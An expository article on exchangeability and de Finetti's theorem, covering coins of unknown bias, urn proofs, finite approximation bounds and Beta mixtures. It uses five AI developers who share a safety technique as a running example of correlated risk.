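# Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem for risks that share an unknown

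## Dependent trials without any influence between them

A series of trials is exchangeable if reordering the outcomes does not change their joint probability. Statisticians use the idea for trials that do not affect one another but whose outcomes give information about one another. For example, five developers of advanced AI might each have a 10% probability of failure, where failure means building a system that does not reliably do what its developer intends. If the five risks are independent, the probability that all five developers succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and the probability that at least one fails is about 41%. If one unknown fact decides all five outcomes, so that either every developer fails or none does, the probability of at least one failure is 10%.

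Each developer's individual risk is 10% in both cases. In the second case, the developers could work in complete isolation but all rely on the same safety technique, which could have a 10% chance of not working. Whether the technique works is then a shared unknown, a single uncertain fact on which all the outcomes depend. The theory of exchangeability explains the gap between 41% and 10%, the cases in between, and how much one developer's success should reassure us about the other four.

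Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) was an Italian mathematician and actuary who held that every probability is some person's degree of belief. He presented exchangeable events, which he called "equivalent", to the International Mathematical Congress in Bologna in 1928, and proved the theorem now named after him. According to *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996), Jules Haag had described the same property in Toronto in 1924, but his proof of the theorem was incomplete. The word "exchangeable" came later, from either George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet.

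### Credences about a coin

A 10% probability that a safety technique fails is usually read as a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. It can't be a frequency, because whether the technique works is a one-off fact with no long run of repetitions. The book chapter *The subjective theory* describes how de Finetti and, independently, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure credences by betting. A person names a number q for some event. An opponent then picks a stake S, and the person pays qS for a bet that returns S if the event happens. Since the opponent may make S negative, which reverses the bet, the person gains nothing by naming a number above or below their real credence.

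Betting also gives a reason for credences to follow the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. This person will pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the statement is true and $30 for one that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100. Most Bayesians add a rule for learning from evidence, which sets the credence in every excluded possibility to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor so that they sum to 1. People's credences are rarely this exact, and someone who hates gambling may refuse a bet for reasons unrelated to belief. De Finetti granted that the numbers are an idealisation.

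Now suppose that somebody picks one of two coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 75% of the time, the other 25%, and they look alike. The example comes from *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a set of notes on the subject. Before any toss, an observer has a credence of 1/2 in each coin, and the probability of heads on the first toss is

½ × ¾ + ½ × ¼ = ½.

The second toss has the same probability of heads, as long as nobody has seen the first. Suppose the first toss then lands heads. Before the toss there were four possibilities: the 75% coin and heads (3/8), the 75% coin and tails (1/8), the 25% coin and heads (1/8), and the 25% coin and tails (3/8). The observed head excludes the two with tails. The remaining two have credences of 3/8 and 1/8, which scale up to 3/4 and 1/4. The probability of heads on the second toss is now

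¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼ = ⅝.

Seeing one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 62.5%, and seeing a tail lowers it to 37.5%. The first toss changes the observer's credence about which coin is in play, and so changes every prediction about that coin, but it has no physical effect on the second toss. The inference also works backwards. An observer who misses the first toss and sees the second land heads should give a probability of 62.5% to the first having landed heads, though no toss can influence an earlier one.

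Trials are independent when learning the outcomes of some does not change the probabilities of the others. In symbols, the probability of any whole series of outcomes is the product of the separate probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ).

Bernardo and Smith (2000) point out in *Bayesian Theory* that under independence, past outcomes provide no information about future ones, so this formula is wrong wherever people expect to learn from experience. Anyone who multiplies 0.9 by itself five times for the five developers must also hold that, if the first four all failed, the fifth would still have a 10% risk.

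The tosses of the unknown coin are not independent, but they become independent for anyone who learns which coin it is. If it is the 75% coin, the next toss then has a 75% probability of heads whatever came before. Such trials are called conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once a further fact is known but may be dependent until then. Two observers of the same coin can therefore disagree about whether its tosses are independent, and both be right, if only one of them knows the bias.

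### The objection that a coin has no memory

For someone who doesn't know a coin's bias, its tosses are dependent. nLab's *de Finetti's theorem*, an entry in an online reference work for mathematicians, explains that past flips hold hidden information about future ones until the bias is known. Many people resist this because the bias is fixed and no toss affects another, so they conclude that the tosses are independent and the observer is merely ignorant of a number. They are right about the coin's physics. But the 41% in the developers' case was meant to be a probability that someone can act on now, without knowing the unknown fact, and for that person the outcomes are dependent.

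The objection comes from frequentist statistics. Frequentists treat the bias as an unknown constant, to which no probability applies, so they regard the tosses as independent whatever its value. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, observes that they nevertheless use past tosses to estimate the bias and predict the next one from that estimate. In practice they treat the tosses as dependent, even though their model treats them as independent.

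O'Neill's test case is the Belgian euro coin, which two statisticians spun 250 times, getting 140 heads. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.066, too high to declare the coin biased at the usual threshold. Many frequentists would then treat the coin as fair, so the 250 spins would not affect their prediction for the next one. Someone who began by thinking the coin was probably close to fair would now put the probability of heads slightly above one half. The second approach seems better for safety questions, where the evidence is thin and a "not significant" result is easy to mistake for knowledge of the failure probability.

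### What exchangeability requires

Calling trials dependent leaves open how they depend on one another, and there are endless ways in which they might. Exchangeability picks out one simple way. Trials are exchangeable when every reordering of the same outcomes has the same probability. Formally, X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if, for every possible series of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and every permutation π of the numbers 1 to n,

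P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = xπ(1), …, Xₙ = xπ(n)).

An infinite sequence is exchangeable if every finite selection from it is. Bernardo and Smith present exchangeability as a person's judgement that the labels on the trials are uninformative. Their example is a drawing pin that someone tosses repeatedly under the same conditions, recording whether it lands point up. Most observers would accept that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, whatever they think about the chance of "point up". If the odd-numbered tosses used a metal pin and the even-numbered ones a plastic-coated pin, many would no longer accept that the order is irrelevant for the combined series.

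Three tosses are enough to check the definition on the unknown coin. The probability of heads, heads, tails in that order is the average over the two coins:

½ × (¾ × ¾ × ¼) + ½ × (¼ × ¼ × ¾) = 12/128.

Moving the tail to the first or second place only changes the order in which the same three numbers are multiplied. The table compares the probabilities of all eight sequences, in 128ths, with those for a fair coin and for an imaginary "sticky" coin. The sticky coin's first toss is fair, and each later toss repeats the previous one with probability 5/8.

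| Sequence | Coin of unknown bias | Fair coin | Sticky coin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHH | 28 | 16 | 25 |
| HHT | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| HTH | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| THH | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| HTT | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| THT | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| TTH | 12 | 16 | 15 |
| TTT | 28 | 16 | 25 |

Each toss of the sticky coin does influence the next. Over two tosses, it is indistinguishable from the coin of unknown bias, because both give heads half the time and both give a second head with probability 5/8 after a first. Over three tosses, the sticky coin is less likely to give HTH than HHT, although both contain two heads and a tail, so its tosses are not exchangeable. For the unknown coin, the three sequences with two heads are equally probable, and so are the three with one head.

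The same symmetry holds for what the observer learns, which does not depend on the order of the results. After n tosses of the unknown coin with h heads, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are 3^(2h − n) to 1. Seven heads in ten tosses give odds of 81 to 1 and a probability of about 74% that the next toss lands heads.

The fair coin's column is exchangeable too. When trials are independent and identically distributed (IID), each with probability p of success, a sequence with k successes in n trials has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This doesn't depend on the order of the successes, so every IID sequence is exchangeable. The first column shows that an exchangeable sequence need not be IID. Its trials have identical distributions, as exchangeable trials always do, because any trial can swap places with the first. But they are not independent, since HHH has probability 28/128 for the unknown coin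 and independence would require ½ × ½ × ½, or 16/128. The unknown coin's column is an average of two IID models, which is still exchangeable even though its trials are dependent. De Finetti's theorem establishes that every infinite exchangeable sequence is an average of IID models.

However, exchangeable trials can still influence one another. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Each draw changes the urn's contents and so affects the next. Yet red-red-black, red-black-red and black-red-red all have probability 1/12, and for any number of draws, reordering the colours leaves a sequence's probability unchanged. The probabilities of the sequences alone therefore cannot show whether one trial affects another, because that depends on how the trials work.

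Both versions of the five-developer example are also exchangeable. With independent risks, any pattern with k failures has probability 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁻ᵏ, whichever developers fail. If one fact decides all five outcomes, the only possible patterns are five failures and none, and reordering changes neither. So judging the developers exchangeable and giving each a 10% risk of failure doesn't settle whether the chance of at least one failure is 41% or 10%. That depends on how much of the 10% is uncertainty about something the developers have in common.

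### Uncertainty about the world and chance within it

In the coin example, risk analysts call uncertainty about which coin is in play, or more generally about which world we are in, epistemic. They call the variation from toss to toss within that world aleatory, from the Latin for dice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, class uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. The boundary can move. A toss is predictable in principle for anyone who knows the coin's full physical state, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes, and *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, adds that writers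 do not always use the terms consistently. But wherever the boundary is reasonably drawn, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's practical warning holds that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent, and that an analyst who treats it as chance may not notice. It makes events dependent only when they share it. If each of the five developers had a separate technique, and evidence about one technique were no evidence about the others, all the uncertainty could be epistemic and the probability of at least one failure would still be 41%.

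## De Finetti's theorem for endless and for short sequences

For trials with two possible outcomes, de Finetti's theorem turns a judgement of symmetry into a formula. Write 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let X₁, X₂, X₃, … be the outcomes of an infinite exchangeable sequence. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the modern statement. There is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n and every series of outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with k failures in it,

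P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The left side is the probability of a particular series in a particular order, such as failure, success, success. On the right, θ (theta) is a possible failure rate, and θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability of the series under the IID model with that rate. The mixing distribution μ (mu) describes how probable the different values of θ are. The integral with dμ(θ) averages over all values of θ from 0 to 1, weighting each by its probability under μ. If μ allows only a few values of θ, the integral is an ordinary weighted sum.

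For the coin of unknown bias, μ gives probability ½ to θ = ¾ and ½ to θ = ¼, and the integral is the average over two coins from the earlier calculation. If the five developers' risks are independent, μ puts all its weight on θ = 0.1. If one fact decides all five outcomes, μ puts 0.9 on θ = 0 and 0.1 on θ = 1. The urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour at every draw is a less obvious case. Its μ spreads evenly over all the values from 0 to 1, so red-red-black has probability

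∫₀¹ θ²(1 − θ) dθ = ⅓ − ¼ = 1/12,

which agrees with the earlier figure. Although no fixed proportion lies hidden in that urn, the colours have the same probabilities as the tosses of a coin whose bias someone picked at random beforehand.

The theorem assumes only that a person judges the order of the trials to carry no information, however many trials there are. They need not believe in a constant failure rate or in any kind of independence. It follows that there is a failure rate θ, that the trials are independent for anyone who knows θ, and that a single mixing distribution μ over θ fits the person's credences. Symmetry alone doesn't determine the shape of μ. The converse of the theorem also holds, so *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach to Finite de Finetti Theorems* (2023) states the theorem with "if and only if".

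Given the failure rate θ, the trials are IID, so by the law of large numbers the proportion of failures converges to θ as the trials go on. A credence about θ is therefore a credence about a long-run frequency. For example, someone whose μ gives 10% to values of θ above one half has a 10% credence that more than half the trials in an endless series would fail.

### A proof with an urn

The proof below uses a link between exchangeability and drawing balls from an urn, which Gavalakis and colleagues trace to work by the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman. If we know that M trials in a long run of N failed, but not which ones, exchangeability makes every arrangement of the failures equally probable. With N = 10 and M = 3, there are 120 arrangements, each with probability 1/120. Shuffling ten balls, three of them marked "failure", and laying them out in a row would give the same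 probabilities. The first few trials therefore behave like draws from an urn without replacement.

Such draws are not independent, because each one changes what is left. The probability that the first two trials both fail is 3/10 × 2/9, or 6.7%. Had we returned the first ball before drawing the second, it would have been 3/10 × 3/10, or 9%. In general, a particular series of n outcomes with k failures has probability

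[M(M − 1)⋯(M − k + 1) × (N − M)(N − M − 1)⋯(N − M − (n − k) + 1)] / [N(N − 1)⋯(N − n + 1)].

The numerator has k factors for the failures and n − k for the successes, and the denominator has n factors, one for the number of balls left at each draw.

If the urn grows while the proportion of failures stays at 30%, the probability that the first two draws are both failures approaches 9%. It is 8.98% with 300 failures in 1,000 trials (300/1,000 × 299/999) and 8.99998% with 300,000 in a million. A few draws hardly change the proportion of failures in a large urn, so each failure factor in the numerator, divided by a factor in the denominator, approaches M/N, and each success factor approaches 1 − M/N. In the limit the draws are independent, with a failure rate equal to the proportion of failures in the urn.

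In reality we don't know M. Let μ_N be the distribution that expresses our uncertainty about the proportion M/N. The probability of our series is then an average over the possible urns, and for large N it is very close to

∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ_N(θ).

This is nearly the theorem, but we still have to show that μ_N converges as N grows. The probability that the first n trials all fail does not depend on N, so the average of θⁿ under μ_N must approach that probability as N grows. This average is the nth moment of μ_N, so every moment converges. For distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1, the moments determine the distribution completely, and if all of them converge then the distributions converge too. Their limit is μ. No other mixing distribution works, because it would need the same moments and so would be the same distribution.

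We need the assumption of an endless sequence to let the urn grow without limit. For a finite sequence of length N, the urn can have at most N balls. An exchangeable sequence of this length is always an average of such urns, but that does not guarantee that it is also an average of IID models.

### Later versions and a computer-checked proof

De Finetti published the theorem for yes-or-no trials in 1929, according to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025). He followed it with a 49-page memoir in 1931, and his 1937 French essay, *La prévision*, extended the result to trials whose outcomes are real numbers. We need this extension if we want to record how much damage an accident does as well as whether it happens. A single failure rate can't describe such trials, so the unknown is a distribution of damage, and μ is a distribution over distributions.

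In 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage proved a much more general version with a geometric argument. Averaging two exchangeable models gives another exchangeable model, so the exchangeable models form a convex set. The IID models are its corners, meaning that they are not averages of other models in the set. Just as every point of a solid triangle is a weighted average of the triangle's corners, every exchangeable model is a weighted average of IID models. Some restriction on the possible outcomes is necessary, because Lester Dubins and Freedman constructed an unusual set of outcomes in 1979 for which the theorem fails. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, reports Hewitt and Savage's remark that the theorem covers every kind of outcome they knew to matter in applied science.

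The theorem now also has a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Cameron Freer announced the work in January 2026 in *formalization of three proofs of de Finetti's theorem* and is the sole author of the conference paper, *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4* (2026). By his count, it has about 43,500 lines and 667 theorems and lemmas. It took him a little under three months, with extensive use of Claude and GPT models. The work covers infinite sequences and contains three proofs from a textbook by Olav Kallenberg, two of them only for real-valued outcomes with finite variance. All three proofs establish the same intermediate result and share a final step, which let Freer check them against one another. When he announced the work, he planned to contribute parts of it to mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

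Freer's version also includes a 1957 result by Czesław Ryll-Nardzewski that makes the required judgement look weaker. A sequence is contractable if any selection of trials, kept in their original order, has the same joint distribution as any other selection of the same size. Years 3, 8 and 20 must then have the same joint distribution as years 1, 2 and 3, but nobody has to consider the years in a different order. Freer's outline of the project, *Exchangeability and de Finetti’s theorem* (2026), proves that for infinite sequences this condition is equivalent to exchangeability. The sticky coin, whose tosses tend to repeat the previous one, is not contractable. Its first and second tosses are both heads with probability 5/16, or about 31%, while its first and third are both heads with probability 17/64, or about 27%.

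### Two developers and one milestone

Suppose two developers are racing to a milestone that exactly one of them will reach first, and we have no idea which is ahead. If losing the race counts as a failure, the series (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability ½, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are impossible. Swapping the developers doesn't change these probabilities, so the outcomes are exchangeable.

No mixture of independent trials reproduces these probabilities. If one did, the probability that both developers lose would be the average of θ² under μ. Since this probability is zero and θ² is never negative, θ would have to be 0 with certainty. The probability that neither loses would be the average of (1 − θ)², which is also zero, so θ would also have to be 1 with certainty, a contradiction. Gavalakis and colleagues credit the example to a 1977 paper by Diaconis. The race corresponds to drawing both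 balls from an urn that holds two, one of them marked "failure".

The race can't be the beginning of a longer exchangeable sequence either. Every pair of trials in an exchangeable sequence has the same joint distribution, so if the first two outcomes always differ, any two must always differ. That is impossible with a third developer, because at least two of any three yes-or-no outcomes agree.

The formula also works for short sequences if we allow negative weights. Janson, Konstantopoulos and Yuan prove in *On a representation theorem for finitely exchangeable random vectors* that every finite exchangeable sequence is then an average of IID models. For the race, we can use weights of −½ on θ = 0, −½ on θ = 1 and 2 on θ = ½. They sum to 1, give "both lose" a probability of −½ + 2 × ¼ = 0, and give each possible result a probability of 2 × ¼ = ½. Other sets of weights also work, so the representation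 isn't unique. Negative weights are useful in proofs, but they can't express uncertainty about a shared unknown, because nobody can have a credence of −½ in a failure rate.

### How negative the correlation can be

In the race, one developer's failure guarantees the other's success, so the two outcomes have a correlation of −1, the lowest possible. Larger groups can't reach it. Take n exchangeable trials, let σ² be the variance of each outcome (for yes-or-no trials with failure probability p, this is p(1 − p)), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them, which exchangeability makes the same for every pair. The total number of failures S then has variance

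Var(S) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The first term adds up the n variances, and the second adds up the covariances of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. A variance can't be negative, so the bracket can't be either, and therefore

ρ ≥ −1/(n − 1).

The limit is −1 for two trials, −¼ for five and about −0.001 for 1,000. The correlation reaches it only when the total number of failures is certain in advance (Var(S) = 0), as when exactly one of n developers wins a race. An infinite exchangeable sequence has to satisfy the inequality for every n, so its correlation can't be negative. This fits the theorem, because in a mixture the covariance of two trials equals the variance of θ.

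A negative correlation therefore rules out a mixture, but a correlation of zero or more does not guarantee one. For example, suppose three trials produce the series (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) with equal probability, so that the number of failures is always even. Any two of these trials are independent, so in a mixture θ would have no variance and would equal ½. The probability of three failures would then be ⅛, but here it is zero.

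Negative dependence can make at least one failure among the five developers more likely than independence does. Suppose that each still has a 10% risk, but that the first failure would lead governments to stop the other four before they could fail. At most one developer then fails, so the five probabilities add up, and the probability of at least one failure is 50%, compared with 41% for independent risks and 10% when one fact decides all five outcomes. The probability of two or more failures falls to zero. The covariance of any two outcomes is 0 − 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01 and the variance of each is 0.09, so the correlation is −1/9.

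A correlation of −1/9 is the lowest the inequality allows for ten trials, so the sequence could not continue to an eleventh developer. It could continue to ten if exactly one of the ten fails, with each equally likely to be the one. Among the first five, each then has a 10% risk, at most one fails, and the probability that one of them does is 50%.

### The first k trials out of n

The two-developer race can't be extended at all, and the halted developers can be extended to ten. If a sequence can be extended to a very large number of trials, the argument with the growing urn suggests that its first few trials should be almost a mixture. Diaconis and Freedman worked out how close they must be in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Suppose that k trials are the start of an exchangeable sequence of length n. For yes-or-no trials, there is always a mixture of IID models such that, for every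 event concerning the k trials, the two probabilities differ by at most

2k/n.

Published versions of this bound differ by a factor of two because authors define the distance between two models differently. Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Relative entropy bounds for sampling with and without replacement*, define it as the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any event, and give the bound as ck/n, where c is the number of possible outcomes of a trial. With c = 2 this is 2k/n. The original paper gives the equivalent bound 2ck/n because it defines the distance as twice that difference.

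A second bound does not depend on the number of possible outcomes. The original paper gives it as k(k − 1)/n for the doubled distance, which makes it k(k − 1)/(2n) for the largest difference. Gavalakis and colleagues give k(k − 1)/(2n) but define the distance as the doubled one, and the race between two developers shows that this bound is too small for that distance. In the race, the two outcomes always differ. Under any mixture, they differ with probability 2θ(1 − θ), averaged over θ, which is at most ½. The largest difference is therefore at least ½ and the doubled distance at least 1, but k(k − 1)/(2n) is only ½ when k = n = 2.

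Bobkov (2005), in *Generalized Symmetric Polynomials and an Approximate De Finetti Representation*, quotes a sharper form of the second bound, 1 − n!/(nᵏ(n − k)!). This is the probability that k draws with replacement from n different balls include a repeat. He notes that letting n go to infinity in this bound proves de Finetti's theorem.

For the five developers, k = 5. The table shows the bounds if the five are the start of a sequence of 10 or of 1,000. The last row comes from comparing five draws without replacement to five with replacement for every possible urn of that size.

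| Largest difference in probability for any event | n = 10 | n = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bound for yes-or-no trials, 2k/n | 1 | 0.01 |
| Bound for any outcomes, k(k − 1)/(2n) | 1 | 0.01 |
| Sharper bound for any outcomes | 0.70 | 0.00997 |
| Actual worst case for yes-or-no trials | 0.17 | 0.0013 |

The first two rows agree only because k is 5. With n = 10, the simple bounds are useless, since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The actual largest difference is much smaller, and it occurs in the example of the halted developers, where exactly one of ten fails. The probability of exactly one failure among the first five is 50%, compared with 33% for five independent risks of 10%. With n = 1,000, replacing the true model with a mixture changes no probability by more than about an eighth of a percentage point, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about which mixing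 distribution to use.

So the quality of the approximation depends on the fraction of the longer sequence that we look at. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* includes examples in which the error shrinks no faster than k/n. An inspector who tests five of ten finished systems should use the urn formula, because if those five pass, only the other five can be faulty. If there are a thousand systems, the inspector can treat the tests as independent given an unknown failure rate.

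### Whether five developers can stand for more

Statisticians call a finite exchangeable sequence extendible if it could be the start of a longer exchangeable sequence, and infinitely extendible if it could be the start of an endless one. De Finetti's theorem holds exactly for five developers if their outcomes are infinitely extendible, and to within a percentage point if they are extendible to 1,000. They are extendible to 1,000 if someone could hold consistent credences about 1,000 developers, all exchangeable, that agree with their present credences about the first five, even if the other developers don't exist.

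If the dependence between the five comes from a common cause, the sequence is easy to extend. Suppose all five rely on one safety technique, and each also has some bad luck of its own. A sixth developer with the same technique would face the same risk, and so would a thousandth, and imagining them gives no reason to revise the probabilities for the first five. In a race, by contrast, if exactly one of five developers comes first, the correlation is −¼. This is the lowest possible for five trials, so the sequence can't be extended even to six. A sixth entrant would have to take some of the others' chances of winning, which would change the credences about the first five.

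Andrei Kolmogorov, who laid the modern foundations of probability theory, held that endless sequences have no place in applications because nobody ever observes one. Vovk finds this hard to dispute but thinks the theorem can still be applied. He distinguishes data that arrive as a batch of fixed size from data that arrive one at a time with no set end. In the second case the sequence is potentially infinite, and the theorem applies if we are prepared to judge all possible later observations exchangeable too. Years of operation and repeated attempts are closer to this second case. Five named companies are a batch, so for them the longer sequence is purely a thought experiment, and its value depends on how believable the imagined companies are.

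Vovk shows that, for an endless sequence of outcomes, no statistical test can distinguish exchangeability from the assumption that the outcomes are IID with an unknown failure rate. A test rejects an assumption when an event occurs that had a low probability, say at most 5%, under every model the assumption allows. If an event has probability at most 5% under every IID model, the same is true under every average of IID models, and every exchangeable model is such an average. So observing a single sequence, however long, can't reveal whether θ was uncertain or fixed from the start.

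For a sequence of fixed length, exchangeability and the IID assumption differ. Vovk's example is a coin that lands heads exactly 500 times in 1,000 tosses. No IID model gives this event a probability above 2.52%, so at the 5% level it counts as evidence against IID tosses, provided that someone chose the test in advance. But an exchangeable model can make the event certain by randomly ordering 500 heads and 500 tails. The difference is much larger when a trial has many possible outcomes. If seven developers finish a race without ties, their finishing positions are the numbers 1 to 7 in some order. The probability that seven independent draws from a common distribution produce each of these numbers exactly once is at most 7!/7⁷, or about 0.6%.

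Five yes-or-no outcomes are far too few for such a test. The two assumptions differ most on the probability that exactly two of the five fail (or exactly three). An exchangeable model can make this event certain, but an IID model can give it a probability of at most 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³, or about 35%. By Vovk's general inequality, an event with a probability of at most 5% under every IID model has a probability of at most about 14% under any exchangeable one. A test at the 5% level would therefore miss a non-extendible group of five at least 86% of the time. Any justification for treating five developers as the start of a longer sequence must come from knowledge of how they affect one another, such as whether one company's failure would stop the others' work or whether only one of them can win.

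## How a shared unknown changes the number of failures

De Finetti's formula gives the probability of one series of outcomes in a particular order. Someone assessing the risk from five developers usually wants to know how many will fail, whichever ones they are. There are C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to place k failures among n trials, and exchangeability gives each of them the same probability. The probability of exactly k failures is therefore

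P(k failures in n trials) = C(n, k) ∫₀¹ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(θ).

The probability that none of n developers fails is the average of (1 − θ)ⁿ over the possible values of θ, and the probability that all of them fail is the average of θⁿ. Suppose there are five developers, and their failure rate θ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, depending on how good their common safety technique is. Each developer still has a 10% risk. The probability that nobody fails is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8⁵, or 66.4%, compared with 59.0% if θ is certainly 0.1. The probability that all five fail is ½ × 0.2⁵, or 0.016%, which is 16 times the figure for independent risks. Both probabilities rise because the graphs of (1 − θ)⁵ and θ⁵ curve upwards, so the average of each curve's values at 0 and 0.2 is higher than its value at 0.1.

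### Why the failures cluster

Let p be the mean of θ. Each trial fails with probability p, so the average number of failures in n trials is np, however uncertain θ may be. For the five developers it is 0.5 in every version of the example. Uncertainty about θ affects how the failures cluster. Two trials both fail with probability θ² for anyone who knows θ, and with the average of θ² for anyone who doesn't. Two independent trials would both fail with probability p². The difference is the covariance of the two outcomes:

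Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[θ²] − p² = Var(θ),

where E stands for the average under μ. Dividing by p(1 − p), the variance of a single outcome, gives the correlation:

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)).

If θ is 0 or 0.2 with equal probability, its variance is 0.01 and the correlation is 0.01/0.09, or about 0.11. *Characterising Infinite Exchangeability by Positive Correlation*, a short online note, sketches the same argument for outcomes of any size. For example, if we record the damage from each accident, the covariance between the damage from two accidents equals the variance of the expected damage given the shared unknown.

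More trials do not average this variance away. Using the earlier formula for the variance of the total, the proportion of trials that fail has variance

p(1 − p)/n + (1 − 1/n) Var(θ).

As n grows, the first term shrinks and the whole expression approaches Var(θ). With 1,000 independent developers at 10% risk each, the number of failures is about 100, give or take 10. If the developers instead share a θ that is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the number is either zero or near 200. The average is still 100, but a result close to 100 is almost impossible.

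### The Beta distribution and the five developers

A mixing distribution with only two values is easy to calculate with, but few people's uncertainty looks like that. Statisticians often use the Beta distribution instead, a family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. It has two positive parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

The mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation between two trials is 1/(a + b + 1). We can hold the mean at 10% by keeping b at nine times a, and change the spread by scaling both up or down. As a + b grows without limit, θ concentrates at 0.1 and the trials become independent. As a + b approaches zero, θ is almost certainly close to 0 or 1, and the trials all succeed or all fail.

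The integral in the count formula also has an exact solution for a Beta distribution:

P(k failures in n trials) = C(n, k) × [a(a + 1)⋯(a + k − 1) × b(b + 1)⋯(b + n − k − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)⋯(a + b + n − 1)].

For whole numbers, this is the urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour at each draw, starting with a "failure" balls and b "success" balls. Under Beta(1, 9), the probability that all five developers succeed is

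9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 = 9/14,

or 64.3%. The table compares four mixing distributions, all with a mean of 10%.

| Mixing distribution for θ | Correlation | At least one failure | Exactly one failure | Five failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly 0.1 (independent trials) | 0 | 41.0% | 32.8% | 0.001% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.09 | 35.7% | 24.7% | 0.05% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 21.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
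| 0 or 1 (all-or-nothing) | 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Beta(1, 9) represents moderate uncertainty, with a 13% probability that the failure rate is above 0.2 and a 0.2% probability that it is above 0.5. Beta(0.1, 0.9) is close to a belief that the problem is either easy or very hard. It puts 62% probability on failure rates below 0.01 and about 8% on rates above 0.5.

Further down the table, exactly one failure becomes less likely, while no failures and five failures both become more likely. Almost no developers fail if θ is near zero, and almost all do if it is near one. As μ puts more weight near these extremes, less remains for the moderate values of θ that typically produce one or two failures. The average number of failures stays at 0.5, so if failures occur less often, more developers must fail when they do occur. Given at least one failure, the average number is 1.2 with independent trials,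 1.4 under Beta(1, 9), 2.4 under Beta(0.1, 0.9) and 5 in the all-or-nothing case.

Birth records show the same pattern. Among 6,115 families with 13 children in nineteenth-century Saxony, seven had only boys among the first 12 and three had only girls. If births were independent and all had the same probability of being a boy, we would expect about 2.3 and 0.9 such families. Letting each family have its own probability, drawn from a Beta distribution, raises these figures to 5.2 and 2.3. The resulting correlation between siblings' sexes is small, but it more than doubles the expected number of families whose first 12 children are all the same sex.

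Correlation reduces the danger if a single failure would be an irreversible catastrophe, but increases it if we only need one developer to succeed. The probability that all five fail is 0.001% if the risks are independent and 10% if the developers all succeed or fail together. The probability that a majority of the five fail is 0.9% under independence and 8.4% under Beta(0.1, 0.9). This difference matters to engineers who have several teams write the same program and use the majority output.

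The correlation alone doesn't determine these figures. Suppose θ is 0.55 with probability 2/11 and otherwise 0. The mean is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.5, as for Beta(0.1, 0.9), but the probability of at least one failure is 17.8% instead of 21.0%, and the probability of five failures is 0.9% instead of 2.4%. The probabilities for two trials depend only on the averages of θ and θ², while those for five trials depend on the averages of all powers up to θ⁵. For the same reason, a conjecture in *Characterising Infinite Exchangeability by Positive Correlation* is false. According to the conjecture, a finite exchangeable sequence can continue forever if no function of the outcomes has a negative covariance between two trials. The earlier example of three trials with an even number of failures is a counterexample, because any two of its trials are independent.

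### One trial depends on the mean, several on the spread

The probability that a single trial fails is p, the average of θ. Someone who is certain that θ is 0.1 and someone who thinks it is 1 with probability 10% and otherwise 0 should therefore accept the same bets on one developer. They disagree about bets on two developers, because the probability that both fail is p² + Var(θ), which is 1% for the first person and 10% for the second. The spread of θ also determines how much a safe outcome should lower our estimate of the probability that the next trial fails.

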